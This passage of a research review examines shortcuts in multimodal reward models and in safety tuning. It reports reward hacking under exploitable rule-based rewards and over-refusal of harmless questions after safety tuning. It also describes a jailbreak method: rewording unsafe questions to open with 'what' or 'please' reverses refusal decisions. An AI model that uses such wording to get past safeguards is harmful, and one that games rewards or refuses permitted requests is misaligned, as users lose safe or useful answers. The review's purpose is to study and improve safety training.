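2. Run the text-only model on a different dataset, and separate the pairs it gets right from those it gets wrong.
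3. Measure the full model's accuracy on each part.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the second part from its accuracy on the first.

Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 pairs right. The full model gets 54 of those 60 right (90%), but only 20 of the other 40 (50%). The degradation is the difference, 40 points, although the overall accuracy of 74% would not look alarming.

Across the six combinations of different training and test datasets, the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The full models did much worse on the pairs that the text-only models got wrong, where looking at the image should have helped most.

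Some of that gap would probably appear even between two models that both used the image. Some pairs are mislabeled or hard for any model, and models with the same starting weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues don't compare two full models trained with different random seeds, which would show how large this effect is. The image-removal test doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the models rely on text.

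### What the wording gives away

In POVID, the inserted errors often come with descriptive details that the question didn't ask for. A reward model can therefore learn to mark down irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one example, neither the full model nor the text-only model preferred the correct one.

Answer length is another cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A rule that favors shorter answers would be right for about two-thirds of POVID and wrong for about two-thirds of RLHF-V, which may partly explain the 47.8%. But length alone can't produce near-perfect accuracy on POVID. When Li and colleagues dropped test pairs until neither the preferred nor the rejected answers tended to be longer, the text-only models' accuracy fell only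 slightly.

The remaining cues are harder to list, let alone balance, and correcting one may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this problem in text models, where aggressive length corrections made some reward models less accurate and reversed their length bias.

Models may also rely on the shortcut because words are easier to learn from than pictures. Splitting each image into more pieces, which gives the model finer detail, somewhat improved the POVID and RLHF-V models' performance on other datasets. But going from six pieces to twelve barely reduced the degradation.

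### Reweighting the training pairs

Li and colleagues' repair gives more weight to pairs that words alone don't settle. A text-only reward model trains alongside the full one. If its loss on a pair is $\mathcal{L}_t$ and the full model's loss is $\mathcal{L}$, the full model trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aware}}=w\,\mathcal{L},\qquad w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}$$

Each update treats $w$ as a fixed number, so the full model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the weight.

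Suppose the wording alone reveals the preferred answer in the first pair, so the text-only model's loss is $\mathcal{L}_t=0.1$, while the full model's loss is 0.3. The weight is $0.1/0.4=0.25$. In a second pair the wording is misleading, so $\mathcal{L}_t=1.5$, and the full model's loss is 0.5. The weight is $1.5/2.0=0.75$. Relative to the first pair, the second therefore counts three times as much as it would in ordinary training. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so running the repaired reward model takes no extra compute.

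Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training distribution fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-Failure Degradation decreased in all six combinations. The 2B and 4B versions of InternVL2 gained less on unfamiliar data, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. Reweighting can only make better use of pairs already in the dataset, and in POVID the text-only model gets 99.5% of the pairs right.

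### Choosing among 64 answers

Li and colleagues then had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks and used the reward models to choose one answer per question. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. MMHal-V is a version of MMHalBench in which the grader is also given the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
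| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved every score. Without it, selection sometimes gave worse results than no selection. Selecting with the standard POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and selecting with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5.

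### What a policy would learn from such a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. Li and colleagues used their reward models only to select answers, so what a policy would learn from them is an inference. A policy trained against the POVID reward model would probably learn to leave out descriptive details, true or false. If the reward model had learned from safety data that refusals usually win, the policy might refuse whenever a question sounded alarming. (A later section covers word cues in safety data.)

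Other experiments have tested policies that can earn their reward without using the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a model on a visual search task, with or without captions that gave away the answer. Both versions learned to earn nearly the full reward. When tested with the image alone, the version trained without captions had improved by 0.323, and the version trained with them by only 0.120.

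Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models on safety questions with simple rule-based rewards. One rule scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusals. A much larger VLM then judged how often the models were reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task properly). Under this rule, the rate was 42.6% for the 2B model and 18.3% for the 32B model. A rule that also checked for keywords from a reference answer reduced the rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the 2B model's rate to 27.7%, because a model can mention objects without having seen them. Since Yao and colleagues designed the first rule to be exploitable, these rates show what a model can learn from a bad reward, but not how often learned reward models cause reward hacking.

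Training on actual preference data can have a similar result. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), reinforcement learning on multimodal preferences raised a 2B model's safety score on SIUO from 43.1 to 72.5 but cut its effectiveness score from 49.7 to 23.4. One would expect these changes from a model that refuses too readily, but they don't show whether the reward depended on the image.

### Newer reward models and their benchmarks

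Reward-model benchmarks also consist of answer pairs, so a model can score well by using shortcuts. Multimodal RewardBench has about 5,000 pairs covering correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images. VL-RewardBench covers general requests, hallucination and reasoning.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a reward model on one preference dataset at a time. On Multimodal RewardBench, the models trained on two text-only datasets, Tulu-3 and Olmo-2, scored 70.1% and 71.4%, slightly better than the 65.3% and 69.8% of those trained on two image datasets, RLAIF-V and MMPR. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, the models trained on image datasets scored much higher, with 92.4% and 95.5% against 60.4% and 57.6%. A good score on Multimodal RewardBench evidently doesn't require preference training with images,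 though the models trained on text saw the images during both tests and could still use what the backbone had learned about images.

Multimodal RewardBench's safety scores are especially hard to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, they ranged from 38.2% to 97.7% depending on the training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small scoring layers on top of frozen Qwen3-VL models and got 99.8% with the 2B model but 18.7% with the 8B model. The relationship between score and answer length reversed between the two models, so they concluded that this category mostly measures length for their reward models. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) reduces the problem by pairing safe and unsafe answers of similar length, although Li, Wen and colleagues' length test suggests that other cues would remain.

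Li, Fan and colleagues also reproduced the kind of shortcut found in POVID. They trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images, so the captions differed in style and length as well as accuracy. The model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and consistently selected captions with more hallucinations. Their alternative is to change one fact in a caption, such as the color of a fence, and leave the rest unchanged.

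In one study, benchmark scores were a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. Two reward models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions. Another, trained on a VLM's own correct and incorrect answers, reduced the share of captions with hallucinated objects among those it selected by 5.1 percentage points, yet it scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the reward models that had not reduced hallucinations.

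Some newer reward models do depend on the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes one that checks what each step of an argument assumes about the picture before scoring that step. Its score fell by 12.5 to 19.2 points without visual input, much more than Li, Wen and colleagues found. No comparable image-removal results establish whether newer reward models in general depend on the image.

### Judges given a black image

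Developers also use general-purpose VLMs as judges. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), Lee, Park and Im had 26 models rate answers from 1 to 10, then rate them again with the image replaced by a black one or an unrelated one. The questions were written so that judging the answers required the image. If a rating goes from $y$ to $\hat y$, the measure is the share of the possible decrease:

$$\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}$$

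A fall from 9 to 5 gives $4/8=0.5$, and an unchanged rating gives zero.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 |

An unrelated image is a fairer test than a black one, because a black image gives the judge no evidence that the answer is wrong. With the unrelated image, GPT-5.1 still kept most of its original ratings, as did LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically to judge. The variation between models suggests that training matters more than size or general ability. Telling the judges to inspect each input separately helped some of them, raising Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's overall reliability score from 0.660 to 0.726.

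Persuasive text can also outweigh the image in a judge's decision. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges and found that adding a plausible explanation made them more likely to accept answers that the image contradicted, even on easy questions they could answer correctly themselves.

### Safety preferences

A reward model could often judge the requests in common safety datasets from their text alone. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, had a VLM rate the safety of requests from 1 to 5, with and without their images, counting 3 or less as unsafe. Adding the image raised the average from 2.79 to 2.95 for SPA-VL and from 1.96 to 2.17 for Safe RLHF-V, so the average rating was in the unsafe range even without the image. Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, however, and the test doesn't show that a reward model trained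 on these datasets would ignore the image.

Their own dataset includes 10,115 questions, each paired with one image that makes the request safe and another that makes it unsafe, much like the design suggested at the end of the previous section. Preference tuning on it, with an added comparison between the images, gave Qwen3-VL-8B an average safety score of 96.4, compared with 95.3 for SPA-VL and 94.8 for Safe RLHF-V. The lead is small, and one of the three models that labeled the requests as safe or unsafe also graded the answers. Tests on Qwen2-VL-7B give better evidence that the image pairs help. Removing the pairs, or replacing one image with a crop of the other, worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal.

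Current judges also gain little from the image when they assess safety. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with human labels on 400 answers to requests whose harm depends on the picture. Gemini-3-Flash caught 32% of the unsafe answers with the image and 28% without it, while GPT-4o caught 34% and 24%. The judges may have lost so little because many answers name what is in the picture.

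Giving judges a reference answer helped more than giving them the image. With both, the shares rose to 48% and 70%. But with the reference, GPT-4o also flagged many safe answers, including short refusals that lacked the reference's detail. A policy trained on those verdicts would probably learn to write longer refusals, regardless of what the image showed.

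## Preference optimization that makes preferred answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so a model can lower it even as both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can undo a text model's refusals. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that it also causes hallucinations in VLMs.

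### A low loss and an improbable answer

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 40. The implicit rewards are −1 and −4, so the margin is 3 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(3)=0.05$, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss is nearly zero even though the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less probable than before training, since $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$.

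mDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues designed to make preference tuning use the image, includes an anchor term against this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\delta\right)$$

They set $\delta$ to zero, so the term depends only on how much probability the preferred answer has gained or lost. In the example, the term is $-\log\sigma(-1)=1.31$, compared with 0.69 for an answer whose probability hasn't changed. DPO updates the pair with a weight of $1-\sigma(3)=0.05$, while the anchor raises the preferred answer's probability with a weight of $1-\sigma(-1)=0.73$, about 15 times as large. An extra anchor to keep the rejected answer's reward negative made little difference in their tests.

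### Where the lost probability goes

When the preferred answer loses probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To find out which happens, they trained three text models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement.

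When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25, however, nearly all of the probability was on "no" and "No" with a space in front. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained probability included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

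This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It multiplies the current activation by a vector stored for each token. DPO moves the activation along the difference between the preferred and the rejected token's vectors. In an invented example, the preferred token "No" is (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (2, −1), and "Yes" is (−2, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), because their shared first component cancels out. A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" twice as much as that of "No", so "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "No" even though it isn't in the pair.

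The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to about 435 harmful requests from SorryBench. They marked refusals as better than other answers and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

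They then tried three repairs. The middle columns give the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus supervised training on the preferred answers | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with supervised training |
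| DPO on refusals and harmful answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

In the third row, the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability, but the models refused more often. Displacement alone therefore doesn't predict harm. The least similar pairs tend to contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, so the lost probability probably went to other refusals.

Filtering has to discard most of the pairs, because refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than about 15% of them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs at all, and reports better results from a method that keeps them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training on the model's own answers helps, because lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability to common tokens. This is not enough protection, since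 the answers in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves and refusal rates still fell.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2025) found that DPO concentrates probability on the most likely next token. After DPO training on image captions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B often assigned that token more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50% to 60% under the paper's own method. These figures don't show whether the favored words fit the image.

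### Shared words in answers about one image

Huang and colleagues argue that paired answers about one image are especially prone to displacement because they share many correct words. Suppose the preferred answer is "a red bus beside a tree" and the rejected one is "a red truck beside a tree". Lowering the probability of the rejected answer may also lower the probability of "tree" in the preferred one. They expect the model to become less confident about what the image shows and to fall back on words that are common in text, a failure they call visual anchor collapse.

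Under DPO, the drop in the preferred answer's probability has to arise after the two answers diverge. Words in a shared opening, such as "a red", have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the margin and DPO does not directly raise or lower their probability. Later, "tree" follows different words in each answer, and an update for one context carries over to the other.

Evidence from text models supports part of the argument. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, calculated for Llama-3-8B whether a small update that lowers the rejected answer would also lower the preferred one. It would for 71.4% of the pairs in their test set. However, shared wording doesn't seem to be a good predictor. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. A score based on the model's activations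 did:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum h_w,\ \sum h_l\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert \sum h_w\Big\rVert^2$$

The sums are over the activations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred ($h_w$) and rejected ($h_l$) answers. The higher the score of the training pairs, the more probability their preferred answers lost.

### ACPO's scaling coefficient

ACPO, short for Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, multiplies only the rejected answer's reward by a coefficient $\alpha$. It starts from a target margin $\tau$ that grows with the number of tokens in the two answers:

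$$\tau=\delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the value in the experiments, two answers of ten tokens each have a target of 2. The coefficient is whatever makes the scaled margin equal to the target. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two implicit rewards,

$$r_w-\alpha\,r_l=\tau\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha=\frac{r_w-\tau}{r_l},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-\alpha\,r_l)$$

For the rewards of −1 and −4 in the earlier example, $\alpha=(-1-2)/(-4)=0.75$. The scaled margin is $-1+0.75\times 4=2$, and the loss is 0.13. Like the reward-model weights in the previous section, $\alpha$ stays fixed within each update.

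If the margin is below the target and $r_l$ is negative, the formula gives a coefficient above 1. ACPO caps it at 1, which gives ordinary DPO. The coefficient shrinks as the margin grows past the target, and reaches zero when the preferred answer's reward alone equals the target. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues kept the coefficient between 0.3 and 0.95.

They describe the coefficient as weakening the push against the rejected answer, but in this example it weakens that push only relative to the push for the preferred answer. Both pushes are stronger than under DPO, which gives each answer a weight of $1-\sigma(3)=0.047$. ACPO gives the preferred answer $1-\sigma(2)=0.119$ and the rejected answer three-quarters of that, or 0.089. The shared opening also no longer cancels out, so ACPO raises the probability of the words "a red", as supervised training on the preferred answer would.

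### Tests on InternVL3

Huang and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3-Instruct, which had not yet gone through preference tuning. They updated only the backbone, keeping the vision encoder and projector frozen. They used about 320,000 preference pairs covering captions, questions with checkable answers, reading text in images, and formatting instructions. For captions, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without the image. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

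The baselines are variants of DPO. IPO pushes the margin toward a fixed value, SimPO drops the reference model and averages over answer length, and β-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected reward by a constant, here 0.95, so it has the same form as ACPO with a fixed coefficient. The table gives scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture (higher is better).

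| Method | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

On this test, ACPO improved on the original models by less than a point, and its main advantage was avoiding the losses that most other methods caused. The gain was larger on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, where the 14B model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO.

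ACPO's answers also beat DPO's in most head-to-head comparisons with Gemini as the judge. But the judging criteria included how closely an answer matched the preferred one in held-out data, which favors a method that trains more strongly on preferred answers.

In the training curves, DPO's average reward for preferred answers rose, then declined after about step 1,000 and ended near +2. Its reward for rejected answers ended near −25. With ACPO, the rewards settled near +10 for preferred answers and −20 for rejected ones. The margin was therefore slightly larger with ACPO, at about 30 compared with 27 for DPO.

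Razin and colleagues define displacement as a lower probability at the end of training than at the start, and these curves don't show that. Implicit rewards start at zero, and with $\beta=0.1$ a reward of +2 means the preferred answers' log-probability had risen by 20 on average. DPO lost much of an earlier gain that ACPO kept. One likely reason for the gain is that GPT-4o wrote many of the preferred answers, so InternVL3 initially gave them low probabilities that had room to rise.

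An ablation removed ACPO's two main parts one at a time. Fixing the coefficient at 1 lowered the POPE score from 89.22 to 86.89 but left the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, at 0.830. Replacing the length-based target with a constant lowered POPE to 88.51 and MMBench to 0.808. However, ACPO with a coefficient of 1 is DPO, and 86.89 is the DPO score in the main results. The ablation therefore repeats the main comparison and adds no evidence about why ACPO works.

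### Does displacement cause hallucination?

In the experiments, ACPO raised the reward for preferred answers and reduced errors on POPE, but the results don't establish that the higher reward caused the reduction in errors. IPO barely changed the reward for preferred answers, yet the 14B model scored 88.71 with it. DPO-Shift raised that reward only about half as much as ACPO did and came within 0.22 points of ACPO's score. DPO also improved the 14B model's score on the English part of OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, from 0.456 to 0.479. This improvement is hard to reconcile with a general loss of confidence in what the model sees.

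Huang and colleagues also compared how much attention the models gave to the image while generating text. Attention to the image was higher with ACPO than with DPO, by 4.66% on average and 13.9% at most. This fits their explanation, but a model can attend to an image without using it correctly, and another effect of ACPO could have produced the difference.

Tests of the anchor provide more independent support. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding only the anchor to DPO reduced the share of Bunny's descriptions with hallucinated objects from 44.3% to 40.3%. An anchor also reduced hallucinations in Chen and Li's experiments, described earlier. So keeping preferred answers probable may well help. But an anchor also adds training on good answers, which could reduce hallucinations even if displacement did no harm.

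A better test would track the probability of individual words that describe the picture and check whether hallucinated words gain the probability that the descriptive words lose. It would also compare models that reach the same margin with different rewards for the preferred answer, and include a model trained on the preferred answers with ordinary supervised training.

It is also unclear how much ACPO's changing coefficient matters. Yang and colleagues found that a smaller constant protects the preferred answers more but reduces the margin. Huang and colleagues, however, tested DPO-Shift only with a constant of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues' method also scales down only the rejected reward, using a weight that depends on how probable the rejected answer is. With a fixed weight, it scored 141.5 on a measure of caption quality, close to the full method's 142.6 and well above DPO's 136.9. A constant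 such as 0.7 might therefore achieve much of ACPO's benefit.

### Refusals in vision-language models

None of these VLM experiments measured refusals, so they don't show whether preference tuning can weaken refusals in VLMs, as Razin and colleagues found it can in text models. The risk should be greatest when developers collect pairs from a VLM that already refuses most harmful requests, because many pairs would then consist of two refusals. Judging by the text results, datasets that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer should be safer. Researchers could test this by repeating the SorryBench experiment with images attached and recording both how often the model refuses and which answers gain probability.

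## Safety training that learns the first word of a question

VLGuard's paired instructions keep a model from deciding whether to refuse based on the picture alone, but the model can still learn a shortcut from their wording. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that LLaVA-1.5 models tuned on VLGuard reversed many of their decisions when the question opened with a different word.

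### A telltale opening in VLGuard

Chen and colleagues counted the first words of the instructions in VLGuard's training data. More than 80% of the safe instructions begin with "what", while "share" begins only unsafe ones, which are answered with refusals. Neither word has much to do with harm, since people can phrase almost any request either way. GPT-4 with vision generated the instructions and probably tended to phrase harmless ones as questions and harmful ones as commands.

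A model can score very well on such data without recognizing harm. Suppose a test has 100 safe and 100 unsafe questions, and 80 of the safe ones but only 2 of the unsafe ones begin with "what". A model that refuses everything except "what" questions has an attack success rate of at most 2%. It also refuses 20 safe questions, but it can avoid most of those mistakes by learning a few more openings common in safe questions. VLGuard's test questions have the same author, so the test can't distinguish a model that follows this rule from one that understands harm.

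### Changing the opening

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues reworded the unsafe test questions to begin with "what" and the safe ones to begin with "share". The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after tuning on VLGuard with the mixed and post-hoc methods described earlier.

| Version | Unsafe answered, original wording (%) | Unsafe answered, "what", one try (%) | Unsafe answered, "what", any of three tries (%) | Safe refused, original wording (%) | Safe refused, "share" (%) |
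|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 64.25 | 74.43 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Mixed tuning | 0.23 | 24.66 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| Post-hoc tuning | 0.23 | 25.34 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |

In the paper's main result, mixed tuning cut attack success from 64.25% to 0.23%, and rewording the questions brought it back to 54.98%. But the 54.98% figure counts a question as answered if any of three rewordings works, while the original wording was tried only once. With one rewording, the rate is 24.66% (the paper's text puts it at 29%). At least one of three independent tries at that rate would succeed about 57% of the time, so the extra tries can account for the increase from 24.66% to 54.98%. They can't account for the whole increase from 0.23%, because rewordings that did not begin with "what" remained ineffective however many were tried.

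The model without safety tuning also answered more of the reworded questions than of the originals, 74.43% compared with 64.25%. Questions that begin with "what" may be easier for LLaVA to answer to the point. The increase of about 24 points after mixed tuning may therefore be partly unrelated to VLGuard.

A bigger problem is that the researchers did not directly check whether answers were harmful. They removed refusals, then asked another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether each remaining answer was relevant. Its instructions mention detail, organization and grammar, but not harm. A careful, harmless answer to an unsafe question therefore counts as a successful attack, while a harmful but badly written one may not. Rewording can also soften a request, for instance by turning a demand for instructions into a request for information, and this method would not detect the change.

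The refusals of harmless questions are stronger evidence because they come from a single try, refusals are easier to identify than harm, and the model without safety tuning refused only 0.36% of the questions with either wording. After mixed tuning, the model answered fewer than one in ten harmless questions that began with "share". The 13B model behaved similarly, and its refusals rose from 4.84% to 92.63%.

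The effect also extends beyond VLGuard's questions. On MM-SafetyBench, the "what" wording raised the mixed-tuned 7B model's attack success rate from 0.60% to 48.81% in three tries, and on FigStep from zero to 20%. Blurring the pictures, adding noise or altering their colors changed the VLGuard results by less than one point, as expected if the shortcut is in the text. A text string optimized to break LLaVA's refusals raised the mixed-tuned model's rate on VLGuard only to 5.54%.

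### Masking a single word

Rewording a question with "Share" turns it into a command and changes more than one word, so a model might react to the grammar or to some other part of the new sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the original sentence, replacing one word at a time with a blank placeholder and measuring how probable a refusal became.

Masking "what" with a placeholder at the start of unsafe questions made the mixed-tuned model much more likely to refuse, while masking "share" at the start of safe questions made it less likely to refuse. The rest of each question stayed the same, so the opening word itself must affect the decision. The placeholder is an unusual input that could affect a model unpredictably, but that would not easily explain why masking the two words had opposite effects.

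### The cue reverses in SPA-VL

The same word can have the opposite effect after training on different data. To build *SPA-VL*, a safety preference dataset of 100,788 examples, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched a large web collection for images related to 53 kinds of harm. For each image, Google's Gemini wrote an easy question and then turned it into a harder question and a statement. Twelve VLMs supplied the answers. GPT-4V compared two answers at a time for harmlessness and helpfulness, in both orders to avoid favoring whichever came first.

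According to Zhang and colleagues, the easy questions typically began with "what" or "how". The researchers added the other two types for variety, which helped. With about 10,000 training pairs in each case, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 2.53% on MM-SafetyBench after DPO on a mixture of all three types, compared with 3.72% to 3.87% after DPO on any one type. But "what" remained by far the most common opening in the dataset.

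Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zhang and colleagues had trained on 30,000 of these examples with reinforcement learning. Beginning SPA-VL's harmless questions with "what" raised the model's refusal rate from about 39% to 79%. The word "please", which is rare in SPA-VL, raised the share of attacks that drew an unsafe answer from about 12% to nearly 30% with one try, and to more than 60% with many.

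This reversal is good evidence that the cues come from the training data rather than the words themselves. It is less clear why SPA-VL produces them. Chen and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches the model to associate the dataset's usual phrasing with refusals, so a question with a rare opening falls outside the pattern. However, they didn't repeat the masking test on this model, and "please" may have changed the requests in other ways.

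Using a classifier trained to detect harm, Zhang and colleagues found no unsafe answers from the same model on SPA-VL's harmful test questions. Chen and colleagues' relevance judge rated 12% of answers harmful before any rewording, which suggests that it counts some harmless answers as harmful. The increases after rewording may therefore be overstated too.

### Unlearning instead of refusals

Chen and colleagues propose to stop training the model on refusals, so that it has none to associate with a question's first word. They instead use machine unlearning, which makes a model worse at producing chosen content while preserving its other abilities. They adapted two unlearning methods from text models.

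Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations for harmful material. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations in a few early layers, $v$ for a fixed random vector and $c$ for a scaling constant, the loss on harmful examples is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,v\rVert^2$$

Each example $x$ is an unsafe question joined to a harmful answer. If the activation is (1, 2) and the random target $c\,v$ is (3, 8), the loss is $2^2+6^2=40$, and training moves the activation toward (3, 8). All harmful examples share this target, so the later layers receive little information about the question. Chen and colleagues applied the loss to layers 4, 5 and 6 with $c=10$.

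Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer. It lowers the probability the model assigns to the unwanted data relative to the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

This loss has the same form, apart from the factor in front, as the penalty on text-only gains in the section on preference optimization that ignores the image. With $\beta=0.6$, the value used in the experiments, the loss starts at 2.31. If an example's log-probability falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.16 and the weight of updates on that example falls from 1 to 0.09. The method therefore nearly stops updating on an example once it has become improbable, whereas maximizing the ordinary training loss would keep lowering its probability without limit and could wreck the model.

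Both methods also train on harmless data to preserve the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues found that the usual way of doing this often made VLMs unstable, so they added ordinary instruction tuning. RMU uses a further term to keep the activations for harmless examples close to their original values.

After RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on VLGuard was 1.29% with the original wording and 10.18% with three "what" rewordings. After NPO, the rates were 2.49% and 12.92%. After mixed tuning, the rate with the rewordings was 54.98%. The model refused 7.56% of harmless "share" questions after RMU and 11.69% after NPO, compared with 91.76% after mixed tuning. Accuracy on four ordinary image tests fell by less than two points after either RMU or NPO.

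### Does an off-topic answer count as safe?

A breakdown in the same paper complicates this result. It sorts the answers to VLGuard's unsafe questions into refusals, off-topic answers, and relevant answers, which count as successful attacks. The columns for reworded questions show results for one try.

| Version | Original: relevant (%) | Original: off-topic (%) | Original: refused (%) | Reworded: relevant (%) | Reworded: off-topic (%) | Reworded: refused (%) |
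|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 64.25 | 30.09 | 5.66 | 74.43 | 21.95 | 3.62 |
| Mixed tuning | 0.23 | 0.00 | 99.77 | 24.66 | 5.20 | 70.14 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 46.42 | 51.09 | 6.99 | 48.72 | 44.29 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 93.96 | 4.75 | 5.06 | 89.29 | 5.65 |

The RMU model refused 4.75% of the unsafe questions, slightly fewer than the model without safety tuning, and gave off-topic answers to 94%. Chen and colleagues present this as a different safety mechanism that doesn't depend on refusal labels.

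An off-topic answer can keep dangerous information from an attacker as well as a refusal can, whether or not the model recognized the danger. For most other purposes it is worse. A user who asks about a hazard in good faith gets no warning and no indication that the model has declined, and may mistake the answer for a malfunction or, worse, for advice. Developers can count refusals and check them for mistakes, but they can't easily tell off-topic answers from ordinary errors.

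Some benchmarks require more than the absence of harm. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) measures safe completion as well as over-refusal, including for harmless instructions paired with a harmful image. An off-topic answer would not complete such a task. The relevance judge's instructions also class vague or badly written answers as off-topic, so some of the 94% may be clumsy attempts to comply.

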